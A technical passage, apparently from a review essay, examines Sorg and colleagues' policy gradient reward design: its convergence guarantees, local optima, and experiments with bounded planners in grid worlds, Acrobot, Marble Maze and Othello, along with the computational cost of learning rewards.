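| The planner never meets a tie | Started most runs from the objective reward |

Some of these departures are minor. A recency bonus of 1 − 1/c is 0.999 when c is 1,000, so capping c at 1,000 would make the number of internal states finite and change the bonus by less than 0.001. Restricting θ to a permitted range keeps it from growing without bound, as λ does, but θ may then stop at the edge of that range, which the theorem does not cover.

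The constant step size matters more, because θ keeps moving with each noisy update instead of settling. But over a run of only 5,000 steps, θ would barely move if the step size shrank as 0.0005/t, because the step sizes would add up to about 0.0045, compared with 2.5 for a constant 0.0005. Schedules that shrink more slowly, such as 1/t^0.6, also satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes under any of these schedules.

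Learning the model creates a different problem. When the bird can see the whole grid, its model improves with experience and soon changes very little, so the agent comes close to meeting the condition. When the bird cannot see the worm from a distance, the model's predictions depend on where the bird has been, and therefore on θ. A change in the reward can then change the model, which changes how the reward affects behaviour. The theorem covers neither this loop nor an agent that learns its policy while PGRD adjusts its reward.

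### Local optima and exploration

Even if every condition holds and β is close to 1, gradient ascent may settle on a poor reward. Suppose an agent that does not plan finds a worm and can eat it for an objective reward of 0.6 or use it as bait for a fish worth 1. To catch the fish, it must then make five right choices in a row, or it gets nothing. Each of the six choices has its own parameter, initially 0, and τ = 1, so the agent starts with even odds at each choice.

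At first, an attempt to fish succeeds only once in 32 tries and yields 0.03 on average, far less than eating the worm. The gradient makes the agent try to fish less often, which gives it fewer chances to improve at the later choices. When the agent follows the true gradient of the average reward per worm with λ = 0.01, it ends up trying to fish about 5% of the time and averages 0.57 per worm. Another stable equilibrium averages 0.78, but to reach it from this starting point, the agent would first have to accept a lower return.

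PGRD also has no way to seek out experience that would improve its gradient estimates. It tries different actions only because the softmax policy is random, and with λ = 0, θ does not change until an action leads to objective reward. In one experiment, the bird's model left out the walls between the corridors, and Sorg found that starting from the objective reward led to "excessively bad exploration". He started from random values between −0.001 and 0.001 instead.

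This is probably because the bird was too confident in its faulty plan. Suppose it is at the right-hand end of one corridor and the worm is at the end of the next. The model predicts that the bird can move straight through the wall and then eat, which scores 0.95. The real route starts by going left, which scores at most 0.95³, or about 0.86. With τ = 100, the bird is about 10,000 times as likely to choose the wall as to choose left (ignoring the chance that a move goes astray). Small random starting rewards keep the scores close together, so the bird tries many more actions.

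A recency bonus would make the search more systematic, but if its weight starts at 0, PGRD must first learn from the bird's existing behaviour that raising it would help.

### What a reward table can express

Planning might seem to limit the policies PGRD can learn, particularly when the model is wrong. Sorg and colleagues prove that it need not, as long as the reward has a separate parameter for every pair of observation and action. With no limit on depth, the planner produces scores Q* that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

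$$Q^{*}(o,a)=R(o,a)+\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\,\max_b Q^{*}(o',b)$$

For a given reward and γ < 1, only one set of scores satisfies this equation. Now choose any scores C(o,a) and set the reward to

$$R(o,a)=C(o,a)-\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\,\max_b C(o',b)$$

If we substitute C for Q* in the Bellman equation, the term the planner adds for the future cancels the term subtracted in the reward. So C satisfies the equation, and the planner's scores must equal C.

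A simple example has a single state that always leads back to itself, two actions, γ = 0.5 and C = (1, 0). The best score is 1, so the formula subtracts 0.5 from each entry and gives R = (0.5, −0.5). Taking the first action forever collects 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. Taking the second action once and then the first forever gives −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0. The planner's scores are therefore (1, 0), which match C as intended.

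The formula uses the agent's own model T, whether or not it is accurate. If the model falsely predicted that the second action led to another state with a best score of 3, the formula would set that action's reward to 0 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.5. The planner would add 1.5 for the predicted state, and the score would again be 0. Because the reward cancels the false prediction, the agent can still have any softmax policy over its observations, however poor its model is. If those observations leave out something important, even the best such policy may perform badly.

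Sorg and colleagues prove the result for unlimited planning and say that extending it to limited depth is straightforward, but the required reward depends on the depth. In the single-state example, a planner that looks one step ahead needs R = (2/3, −1/3) to produce scores of (1, 0). The first score is 2/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 1, and the second is −1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.

The proof shows that a suitable reward exists, but PGRD still has to find it. To use the formula directly, a designer would need to know which scores C lead to good behaviour, and would then have little need for PGRD. Gradient ascent takes small steps, each based on an estimate of what improves the return nearby, and it can get stuck before reaching that reward.

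A poor model can make the search harder, even though it leaves the set of possible policies unchanged. To raise the best score at one observation without altering any others, PGRD would have to raise the reward there and lower the reward for every action the model predicts will lead there. A gradient update does not make these corrections automatically, so PGRD must undo the unwanted changes through further experience. In the experiment with the missing walls, the bird eventually reached the best return, but the faulty model slowed learning by a factor of more than ten.

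### How strong the guarantee is

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) grades methods that change rewards or other guidance during learning by their guarantees. The highest grade, G1, requires a proof that the method leaves the original optimum exactly unchanged. G2 requires a proof that the agent recovers the original solution in the limit. G3 covers any other formal result, such as local convergence or a bound on performance. Methods that have no formal result but use measured performance to adjust the learning signal receive G4, and the rest receive G5.

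PGRD's grade is G3 with an asterisk, which means that the proof concerns the method's own objective and does not show that the changed reward preserves the original task's optimal policy. Bahrpeyma classes PGRD as reward replacement rather than shaping, which keeps the task reward and adds a term to it. This classification fits the bird with four features, since PGRD can reduce the weight on the objective reward to zero.

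G3 fairly describes the theorem, which establishes convergence to a local equilibrium of an approximate gradient. Qualifying for G1 would not necessarily make PGRD better for a bounded agent, since preserving the optimal policy does little for an agent that cannot reach it.

Bahrpeyma finds that none of the additive shaping methods he counts both adjusts the reward according to measured performance and has a G1 guarantee. He does not claim that the combination is impossible, and his selection of papers is not a systematic review. He suggests that the gap arises because choosing a reward for its measured effect does not restrict it to forms that preserve the optimal policy. A designer could impose that restriction separately, for instance by having the algorithm learn the function of state used in potential-based shaping. But the restriction would also exclude rewards like the one that keeps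 a short-lived agent eating worms when fishing is the better long-run policy.

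## Experiments with fixed-depth planners

Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD by comparing the same planning agent with and without it. They switched it off by setting the step size to 0, which keeps the internal reward at its initial value. Three of the four experiments used the bird in its grid of dead-end corridors, with planning depths from 0 to 6, and the other used a simulated robot arm. In all but one experiment, the internal reward started equal to the objective reward, so the agent without PGRD was an ordinary planner pursuing what the designer wants.

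In these experiments, one in ten of the bird's moves fails and takes it in a random direction, or nowhere if a wall is in the way. Each new worm appears five or six moves from the last one. Allowing for failed moves, a bird that always takes the shortest route needs about 6.9 steps per worm, so no bird can average more than about 0.144 worms per step. Sorg and colleagues reported returns only as learning curves. The scale of the curves for a visible worm ends at 0.15, just above this maximum.

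| Experiment | Agent's model | Starting reward | Lives averaged per curve | Steps per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible worm | Learned, becomes accurate | Objective reward | 130 | 5,000 |
| Missing walls | Fixed and wrong | Random, close to 0 | 36 | 50,000 |
| Hidden worm | Learned, wrong about worms | Objective reward | 260 | 5,000 |
| Robot arm | Given, perfect | Objective reward | 80 | 50,000 |

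### When the only limit is planning depth

When the bird can see the worm, it learns its model by counting how often each action has led to each outcome. The model is quite accurate after about 1,500 steps. PGRD did not improve the bird's performance at depth 6, where its plans always reach the worm.

At every planning depth below 6, the bird with PGRD did significantly better than the bird without it. Both birds were learning the same kind of model, so better predictions can't account for the difference.

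The rules of the grid suggest how much there was to gain. At depth 4 the bird can plan for a worm four moves away. After it eats, the next worm is farther away than that, so every plan scores 0 and the bird acts at random until it comes within range. With an accurate model and the objective reward, it would need about 14 steps per worm, twice as many as the best bird.

Sorg and colleagues tried two sets of features. The first was a table with a separate weight for every pair of observation and action. Sorg reports 324 weights, but the grid he describes has only 135 such pairs, so the rest presumably belong to situations that never occur. The second was the four recency features, which include the time since the bird last visited a square.

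With the table, birds at all planning depths approached the best possible return within 5,000 steps, even the bird at depth 0, which does not plan. The table does not use the bird's history, so this gain cannot come from extra memory, as a gain from recency features might.

With the recency features, the bird came close to the best return at depths 3 to 5, and got there faster than with the table. At depths 0 to 2 it settled at a lower return. On the published plot, the depth-0 bird with PGRD did about as well as a bird that looks one step ahead without PGRD.

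The shape of the grid probably explains why depth 3 makes the difference. From the end of a corridor, the bird has to make two moves left and one up or down to reach a square in another row. Its plans can include that square at depth 3, and it may not have visited the square for some time, whereas plans at depth 1 or 2 include only squares in the corridor it has just come through. Once the bird is back in the left-hand column, in the worm's row or the row next to it, the worm is at most three moves away and the objective reward can guide it.

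At depth 0, the bonus for squares not visited recently has no effect, because it adds the same amount to the score of every action on the bird's current square. That leaves the bonus for actions not taken recently, which Sorg had included as a redundant feature, expecting PGRD to ignore it. He does not report its final weight.

The bird learns faster with the recency features because their weights apply everywhere. If finding a worm raises the weight on unvisited squares, the bird searches all three corridors more thoroughly. A table entry applies only to one action on one square with the worm in one place, so the bird has to learn about each situation mostly separately. However, the table can represent a good policy at any planning depth, while a designer who chooses the recency features assumes that they suit the agent's limitation.

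### When the model has no walls

In the next experiment, the bird had a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors. With the table of rewards, which can in theory compensate for any model, birds at all depths eventually reached the best return, but deeper planners took longer. The bird at depth 0, which ignores the model, learned fastest. With a correct model, deeper planning had always helped.

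Starting from the objective reward had worked well when the bird's only problem was that its plans were too short. A bird that cannot plan far enough ahead to reach a worm has no preference among its actions, so it wanders and soon finds one. But a bird that keeps trying to go through a wall gets free only when a move takes it in a direction it didn't choose, which by a rough calculation takes hundreds of steps.

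Even when the bird then eats, it learns little from the accident that freed it. The trace records the actions the bird chose, mostly pushes against the wall, rather than the directions it actually moved. The bird was also nearly certain to choose each push, so the gradient for that choice is close to zero.

The small random starting rewards avoid this problem, but the bird then has to learn even to eat a worm on its own square, which a bird that starts from the objective reward does from the outset. They also make the comparison with PGRD switched off less informative than the differences between depths. Without PGRD, the bird keeps its random rewards and acts almost at random, so it is easy to beat.

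Sorg and colleagues attribute the more than tenfold delay in learning to the poor model, but this experiment, unlike the first, also started with random rewards, which may explain some of the delay. Testing a bird with a correct model and the same random start would have separated the two effects, but they report no such run. The evidence that deeper planning slowed learning is stronger, because those birds differed only in depth and in the settings chosen for each.

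### When the worm is hidden

In the third experiment, as in the earlier one by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, the bird could not see the worm until it stood on the same square, and its learned model predicted worms wherever the bird had found them before.

Without PGRD, birds that looked ahead using the objective reward earned a lower return than the bird at depth 0. PGRD with the recency features raised the return at every depth, slightly at depth 0 and significantly at greater depths.

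Sorg reports in his thesis that with the table of rewards, the bird did no better with PGRD than without it at the depths he plots, 0 and 6. On the middle square of a corridor, the bird sees the same thing whether it is on its way in and should go right or on its way out and should go left. A table that assigns rewards to observations has to treat the two cases alike. The recency features distinguish them, because on the way out the bird has just visited the end of the corridor.

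The model was wrong in this experiment too, but planning helped once PGRD had changed the reward. This was probably because the bird had learned the walls correctly and was mistaken only about the worms, so it could still plan routes to squares it had not visited recently. With the walls missing, the routes themselves were wrong, and the table had to correct the error situation by situation.

The birds with PGRD still fell short of what was possible. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal could average about 0.105 worms per step, while the scale of the published curves ends at 0.08. The shortfall may come more from the reward features than from the gradient ascent. In a version of the same world where moves never fail and the bird can plan without limit, Sorg searched directly for the best fixed reward based on recency. An agent with that reward averaged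 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.1153 for an agent that kept track of where the worm could be.

### Acrobot

The fourth experiment used Acrobot, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A robot arm with two links hangs from a fixed shoulder, and the agent has three actions and can apply torque only at the elbow. The designer's reward is 1 when the tip of the arm rises one arm's length above the shoulder, after which the arm returns to its resting position. To reach that height, the agent has to swing the arm back and forth to build up speed.

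The agent has a perfect model, but the joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it cannot work out a score for every state in advance. It plans by trying out sequences of actions from its current state. At depth 6 there are 2,187 sequences of seven actions, and these are too short to find the best action in any state.

The internal reward had one feature for the objective reward and five for each of the three actions, covering the two joint angles, the two joint speeds and the height of the tip. That makes 16 features, though Sorg and colleagues report 13.

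With the objective reward, the agents at depths 0 and 6 performed equally badly. PGRD improved both, and the depth-6 agent then outperformed the depth-0 agent, which is the older method OLPOMDP. Looking ahead therefore helped even when the agent could not look far enough to reach the goal, provided PGRD could supply a closer reward.

Success was still rare. The scale of the published curves ends at 0.0025, so even the best agent raised the tip no more than about once in 400 steps, or about 125 times in a life of 50,000 steps. PGRD changes θ only when the agent succeeds. With so few updates, the designer's choice of features matters a great deal. Height is a strong hint, and earlier researchers had used it as the objective reward. Sorg and colleagues do not compare PGRD with a planner that pursues a fixed reward for height, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement required adaptation.

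### How much a better start is worth

In their experiments, Sorg and colleagues changed the starting reward only when they also changed the model. Guo, Singh and Lewis varied it more directly in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*. They used a similar maze, with food in the corridors and a shelter that breaks down one step in ten and stays broken until the agent repairs it. Their planner, UCT, looked only two steps ahead and sampled possible futures instead of working through all of them.

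Four agents faced a sequence of 200 tasks, each with a new value for food and a new penalty for a broken shelter. One agent used only the objective reward, without PGRD. The other three added a single recency feature to the objective reward and used PGRD to adjust the feature's weight. At the start of each task, the first of these three reset the weight to 0, so that it began with the objective reward. The second kept the weight from the previous task. The third predicted a good weight from the new task's objective reward, using what PGRD had learned in earlier tasks.

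The agent without PGRD did worst, and the one that predicted its starting weight did best, whether tasks lasted 50, 200 or 500 steps on average. The best agent's advantage over the one that reset the weight shrank as the tasks grew longer, because PGRD had more time to make up for a poor start.

Keeping the old weight helped in tasks of 50 steps but did more harm than good in tasks of 500. It may hurt in long tasks because it can have the wrong sign for the new task, which PGRD has to correct before the weight can help. When Guo and colleagues calculated the best weights for 100 combinations of food value and shelter penalty, every one was either between 0.30 and 0.90 or between −1.00 and −0.58. An agent that needs food should explore, while one that needs its shelter should stay near it. In a short task, PGRD has little time to learn from scratch, so even an unreliable starting weight can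 be useful.

### Tuning, cost and scale

The bird's curves show PGRD with its best settings, because Sorg and colleagues chose the step size and the trace's decay β separately for each curve. They tried six values of β and step sizes from 0.000001 to 0.01. The chosen step sizes suggest that they tested about twenty, which would make about 120 combinations per curve. The bird without PGRD had no settings to tune, since β has no effect when the step size is 0. A step size of 0 was also among the options for PGRD, so tuning could hardly make it do worse than the bird without it.

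The curves are averaged over 36 to 260 lives, so lucky choices of settings are unlikely to explain gains that Sorg and colleagues describe as significant. The bigger problem is that PGRD is meant for a designer with one agent and no second chance, who cannot try 120 settings first. Good settings also don't carry over easily. The best step size was 0.01 for the bird at depth 0 with recency features but 0.0003 at depth 1, and in Acrobot at depth 6 it was 0.000003. The experiments do not show how PGRD performs with a setting chosen in advance.

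A bad setting can make learning unstable as well as slow. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016), a later paper that uses a neural network as the internal reward, reports that the original PGRD could make the network's weights diverge because its gradient estimates were so noisy.

On a grid this small, the bird may not have needed PGRD at all. At depth 3, each round of planning with PGRD and four recency features takes about 55,000 multiplications, most of them for the gradient. Planning to depth 6 with the objective reward takes about 22,000 and gives the best possible behaviour as soon as the model is accurate. With the larger table of rewards, PGRD compares even less favourably. The experimenters imposed the limit on the bird's planning depth, and raising it would have taken less computation than using PGRD to compensate for it.

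Acrobot is the more realistic case. Each extra step of planning triples the work, and computing the gradient takes about as much work as two or three extra steps. Even with those steps, the agent would still be unable to plan far enough ahead to find the best action. Sorg acknowledges in his thesis that he did not account for the computation needed to find a reward, and he suggests that future work should compare this with using the same computation for the agent itself.

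## Planners that sample, and the comparison with scoring the end of the search

Acrobot's planning tree stayed small enough to search because each action leads to exactly one next state. In a problem with four actions and 1,000 possible next states for each, there are 64 billion paths of three actions. Calculating a score for every state in advance is also impractical when there are too many states, as in the board game Othello, which has an estimated 10²⁸.

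Sorg and colleagues extended PGRD to two planners that sample only part of the tree, Sparse Sampling and UCT. They then compared PGRD with an older way to compensate for short plans, which adds an estimate of future value at the last state of each imagined path. As before, Sorg's horizon H is d + 1, the number of actions in a plan.

### Sparse Sampling

Sparse Sampling needs only a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The planner draws C next states for each action, does the same from each of those states, and stops after H actions. It then works back to the current state, averaging over the samples for each action and using the value of the best action at each state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng show in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that the running time with k actions grows as (kC)^H, regardless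 of the number of states. Two samples per action would reduce the 64 billion paths to 512.

Kearns and colleagues prove that with enough samples the agent's behaviour comes as close to optimal as the designer likes, but their proof requires a very large number. For four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a loss of at most 0.1, their formulas give a horizon of 101 and about 9 trillion samples per action at every node. In practice, a planner must use far fewer.

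With few samples, the scores are noisy, and their maximum is too high on average. Suppose each of four actions yields 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so each is worth 0.5. With two samples per action, each estimate is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the highest of the four averages 0.84. The planner passes this overestimate up the tree, where the next maximum can increase it further.

For PGRD, the sampling adds a second source of randomness to the agent's choice. The softmax policy was already random, and now the scores it uses depend on which tree the planner happened to draw. Writing i for the tree, the probability of an action is

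$$\mu(a\mid s;\theta)=\sum_i p(i\mid s)\,\mu(a\mid i;\theta)$$

Estimating this sum would mean drawing many trees at every step. Sorg and colleagues avoid that by noticing that Sparse Sampling draws its tree without looking at the reward. It could draw the whole tree first and fill in the rewards afterwards, so p(i|s) does not contain θ. The probability of drawing tree i and then taking action a is p(i|s)μ(a|i;θ), and the gradient of its logarithm is

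$$\nabla_\theta\log\left[p(i\mid s)\,\mu(a\mid i;\theta)\right]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\mu(a\mid i;\theta)}{\mu(a\mid i;\theta)}$$

The tree's probability drops out of the gradient for the same reason that the probabilities of the environment's responses do. PGRD can therefore treat the tree as part of the agent's internal state and add to the trace only the gradient for the tree the agent used. The usual gradient recursion applies, with an average over the C samples replacing the sum over all outcomes. The gradient estimates are noisier, because the same state now produces a different tree, and a different gradient, on each visit.

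Sorg and colleagues state that this version converges under the same conditions as the original, though they omit the proof again.

### UCT

Sparse Sampling's running time still grows exponentially with the horizon H, and no planner can avoid this without further assumptions. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a tree with two actions at every state and a single reward at a randomly chosen leaf. A planner that has only a simulator must try on the order of 2^H paths to find the reward.

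UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) introduced in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, does not try to cover the tree. It simulates N trajectories of H actions each, so its work grows only as N × H, and it uses the results of earlier trajectories to steer later ones. The score Q(s,a,k) is the average return from step k onwards over all trajectories that took action a in state s at that step. UCT first tries every action once, in random order. After that it chooses the action with the highest value of

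$$Q(s,a,k)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s,k)}{n(s,a,k)}}$$

where n counts how often the search has visited the state, or tried the action there, at step k. Suppose that after 100 visits one action has an average of 0.6 from 80 tries and another has 0.4 from 20. With c = 1 the totals are 0.84 and 0.88, so UCT next simulates the action that looks worse but has had fewer tries. This bonus only directs the search. When the agent acts in the world, it applies the softmax policy to the averages at the current state.

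PGRD needs the gradient of those averages, and Sorg and colleagues use

$$\nabla_\theta Q(s,a,0;\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{I_j(s,a,0)}{n(s,a,0)}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\nabla_\theta R(s_k^j,a_k^j,s_{k+1}^j;\theta)$$

Here I_j is 1 if trajectory j began with action a and 0 otherwise. The internal reward may depend on the next state as well as the current one. The formula averages the discounted reward gradients along the trajectories that began with a. The agent can add up these gradients while it simulates, and it needs the result only for actions at its current state. The internal reward can be any differentiable function, including the neural networks used in later work.

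Suppose 60 of 100 trajectories begin by going left, and 45 of those enter square X on their third move. With γ = 0.95, the gradient of the score for going left with respect to the reward for entering X is 0.95² × 45/60, or about 0.68. This formula ignores the fact that UCT's tree depends on the reward. A higher reward at X would also lead more trajectories to X, so the share would not stay at 45/60.

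Sorg justifies this by citing Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT is consistent, which means that its scores approach those of a full planner as the number of trajectories grows without limit, whatever route the search took. A search with 100 trajectories is far from that limit. UCT's simulated choices change when θ crosses a threshold at which two actions swap rank, so the formula gives the correct slope between thresholds but misses the jumps at them. Sorg calls the UCT version approximate and does not claim that it converges.

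### A value at the end of the search

The older remedy goes back to Claude Shannon's 1950 proposal for computer chess. A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it stops after a few moves and scores the position it has reached. In general form, the planner adds a leaf value L to the return of each path, according to the path's last state:

$$U^{L}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^tR_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma^HL(s_H)$$

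The traditional ideal for L is V*, the return an optimal agent would collect from that state onwards.

Leaf values do not look like a change to the reward, but Sorg and colleagues prove that they amount to potential-based shaping. This adds γL(s′) − L(s) to the objective reward for every move from s to s′. Suppose a path passes through three states with L equal to 2, 5 and 3, and γ = 1. The two moves add 3 and −2, a total of 1, which is the last value minus the first. The 5 in the middle has no effect. In general,

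$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left[R_O+\gamma L(s_{t+1})-L(s_t)\right]&=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^tR_O+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^tL(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^tL(s_t)\\&=U^{L}-L(s_0)\end{aligned}$$

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. This leaves the return with the leaf value, minus L(s₀). L(s₀) is the same for every plan from the current state, so it doesn't affect the choice of plan.

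An approximate planner might behave differently under the two schemes, because it also compares partial paths during its search. Sorg says it is easy to show that the planners he used behave the same under both. This is because switching to the leaf-value scheme changes the scores of all partial paths from a given state inside the tree by the same amount, the value of L at that state.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping is the only form of addition to the reward that is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged without further assumptions about the environment. They also traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to additions that lack this form. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for agents that learn without a model, potential-based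 shaping has the same effect on updates as changing the starting values.

General rewards can do everything that leaf values can, and more. Sorg and colleagues prove this with two paths that start in s₁ and end in s₃, one passing through s₂ and the other through s₄. The agent takes the same two actions on both paths, and neither earns any objective reward. With potential-based shaping, each path gets γ²L(s₃) − L(s₁), so no choice of L can give them different returns. A general reward of −0.1 for entering s₄ can. A designer who can choose any reward therefore gains nothing by adding leaf values.

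### Errors inside the tree

This extra freedom doesn't help a planner whose only fault is a short horizon. If the planner searches every path with an accurate model, putting V* at the leaves supplies exactly the value that the horizon cut off. Its scores are then optimal, and no reward can improve on them. The bird that could see the worm was such a planner once it had learned its model, so correct leaf values would also have made up for its short plans.

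Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) give another example in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*. Their agent searched a grid for good rocks, whose quality it had to check, and earned 10 for each good one it sampled and 10 for leaving. With a short horizon, it tended to leave early because the exit was a certain reward within reach. Eck and colleagues built the complete planning tree and added a hand-made potential that discouraged leaving before the agent was sure about the rocks, and the agent then earned much more. All three potentials they tried helped at the shortest horizons, and none did significantly worse than no shaping at any horizon tested.

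Sampling errors, by contrast, arise at every level of the tree, so using V* at the leaves does not correct them. UCT adds an error of its own, which Sorg calls search control bias. Suppose going left leads to a square with four exits, one to a goal worth 1 and three to pits worth nothing, while going right always yields 0.4. A full planner takes the best exit and scores left at 1. UCT has to try each exit once, so after four visits its average for left is 0.25, and right looks better. The average rises only as later trajectories settle on the good exit, which may not happen if there are few trajectories.

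A general reward can correct this by rewarding the move to the left directly. A leaf value can influence that move only through the states where trajectories end, and trajectories from other parts of the tree may end in those same states.

PGRD-UCT's gradient is most accurate when the planner samples so many trajectories that the reward hardly affects where the search goes, but general rewards can help most when it samples few. A designer might also question the choice of planner rather than its reward. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best kind of tree search for an agent that plans as it acts.

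### Marble Maze

Sorg and colleagues tested these ideas in Marble Maze, a five-by-five grid with the start and goal in opposite corners and eight pits placed at random on the other squares. The agent receives an objective reward of 1 for reaching the goal, then returns to the start. From a pit, every action leads back to the start with no reward. One move in five takes the agent sideways instead of in the intended direction. Each trial used a new maze, chosen at random from the solvable ones.

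For example, suppose an agent moving alongside a pit slips in one time in ten. If the planner samples the move twice, there is an 81% chance that neither sample shows the slip, so the move looks perfectly safe. Otherwise, at least half the samples end in the pit, and the move looks far worse than it is.

The agents learned their models from experience and started from the objective reward. PGRD adjusted either a table of general rewards, R(s,a,s′), or a table of leaf values, L(s), in the form of potential-based shaping. Comparison agents learned leaf values with SARSA, a standard method that estimates future objective reward from experience. SARSA's target is roughly V*, whereas PGRD adjusts the leaf values to make this particular planner perform as well as possible. Because the maze is small, Sorg and colleagues could also calculate V* exactly.

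The experiments used Sparse Sampling with C = 2 and averaged 100 trials of 120,000 steps at horizons from 1 to 4. General rewards beat both kinds of learned leaf values at every horizon and brought the agents close to optimal behaviour. A longer horizon helped slightly with the objective reward alone. It hurt when V* was used at the leaves, because planning further with a perfect leaf value only adds sampling error, and the agent with a horizon of 1 did better than the one with a horizon of 3.

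The leaf values from SARSA did better than those from PGRD. Both kinds come from the same table, so PGRD had not found the best leaf values. The experiment therefore compares what each method could learn in the time available rather than the best each could achieve.

The leaf-value table is also smaller, with one value for each of the 25 squares, while the reward table has up to 300 entries that describe possible moves. General rewards did better even at a horizon of 1, where the reward cannot depend on a longer path. This is probably because the reward table can give a risky action the same reward whatever outcome the planner samples, which removes the sampling noise completely. Leaf values cannot do this because they depend only on where the agent lands.

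Sorg and colleagues tested UCT in a version of the maze where moves never fail, so that randomness in sampled outcomes could not be mistaken for search control bias. They gave the planner 100 trajectories and averaged the results over 50 trials. General rewards again led to near-optimal behaviour at every horizon tested, from 1 to 15. Both the leaf values from PGRD and V* worked better at a horizon of 5 than at 15.

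At a horizon of 5, the agent did better with the leaf values PGRD learned than with V*. So an accurate estimate of what an optimal agent would collect is not always the best leaf value for an agent that searches badly.

### Othello

Othello, which appears only in Sorg's thesis, is far too large a game to calculate V*. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move flips every straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the player with more discs at the end wins. A game lasts close to 60 turns. The objective reward, given at the end, is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

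Sorg adjusted only the black player's reward. White was a fixed UCT agent with the same horizon and the objective reward. It was a weak opponent because that reward is 0 until the game ends. Sorg points out that with a horizon of 2, such an agent plays at random until the last two moves. By the same reasoning, it would play at random for most of the game with a horizon of 16, and for nearly half of it with a horizon of 32.

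Both players ran 100 trajectories per move and assumed the opponent would choose the move that was worst for them. Because games end, Sorg replaced PGRD's usual update with REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method. The trace starts at zero in each game and does not decay. θ changes once, at the end of the game.

This time the two kinds of reward used the same 64 features, one per square. Each feature is 1 if black holds the square, −1 if white does and 0 if it is empty. The general reward adds the weighted sum θ·φ(s′) for the new position after every move. The potential-based reward adds θ·φ(s′) − θ·φ(s), so only the final position counts. A disc in a corner can never be flipped, so the general reward counts it in 15 positions if black takes the corner on the second move of a 16-move trajectory, but in only 3 if black takes it on the fourteenth. The disc adds the same amount to the leaf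 value in both cases.

Using the same features removes the objection about the size of the tables. But the general rewards in this experiment then no longer include the potential-based ones, so the best general reward is not guaranteed to be at least as good as the best potential-based one.

Sorg compared these rewards with leaf values that SARSA learned while black played, and with leaf values from a million games of self-play between learners that did not plan.

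Averaged over 30 trials, general rewards did no better than leaf values at a horizon of 2. Sorg had expected this, because a path of two moves leaves little room for search control bias. The size of the game supports his reasoning, since an estimated game tree of 10⁵⁸ over nearly 60 turns implies about ten legal moves per turn. At that rate, 100 trajectories are about enough to try every pair of moves once.

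At a horizon of 16, general rewards clearly beat every kind of leaf value. Scores at different horizons aren't comparable because the white player changed with the horizon, so Sorg also ran the horizon-16 agent with general rewards against the horizon-2 white player. It averaged about 0.94 per game, compared with 0.88 for the horizon-2 agent with leaf values from self-play. This shows that the longer horizon and the general reward together made a stronger player, but not how much each contributed. The horizon-16 agent also simulated eight times as many moves before each turn.

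At a horizon of 32, general rewards were ahead after 50,000 games, but only because the agent learning leaf values with SARSA had got worse after its first 15,000. The best general reward was not statistically different from SARSA's best leaf values. SARSA also declined after early gains at horizon 16. Sorg hypothesizes that SARSA came across good leaf values by chance as it moved towards V*, which does not depend on how the planner works. PGRD, which takes the planner into account, improved steadily with both kinds of reward.

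Sorg suspects that at a horizon of 32 the search control bias had become too strong for either remedy. With 100 trajectories, UCT can guide only about the first two moves. The other 30 are close to random, so a reward that adds up positions along the way mostly counts positions reached by chance. He expects the advantage of general rewards to return with more trajectories, or perhaps with features that describe more than who holds each square, but he reports neither experiment.

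## Atari games and the cost of learning a reward

The early results leave out the computation needed to find a good reward, as Sorg acknowledges at the end of his thesis. The designer might do better to use that computation for deeper planning or for tuning the agent's other settings.

Computing the reward takes time even after a good reward has been found. In an extreme case, the reward could be 0 for the move a strong Othello program would choose and −1 for every other move. A planner that always takes its highest-scoring action would then play Othello well, but only because computing its reward means running that program at every imagined move. Sorg was still hopeful about PGRD because the computation it adds grows only linearly with the number of reward parameters.

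### Weak and strong mitigation

Bratman, Singh and colleagues gave the first reply in *Strong Mitigation* (2012). Weak mitigation occurs when some internal reward would lead a given agent to a higher objective return than the objective reward does, regardless of the resources needed to find that internal reward. Strong mitigation takes those resources into account.

Suppose a designer gives an agent 10 milliseconds per decision. In that time, the agent can either plan eight steps ahead, or plan six steps ahead and also adjust its reward. Weak mitigation only requires the six-step planner to do better with some other reward than with the objective reward, while strong mitigation requires the six-step planner that adjusts its reward to do better than the eight-step planner.

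In general, let x stand for the planner's settings, such as its depth, and let t(x) be the time it takes per decision and U(x) its objective return. The subscript C marks the same planner with a reward learner attached. Strong mitigation holds at a budget B if

$$\max_{x:\;t_C(x)\le B}U_C(x)\;>\;\max_{x:\;t(x)\le B}U(x)$$

It can hold at one budget and fail at another.

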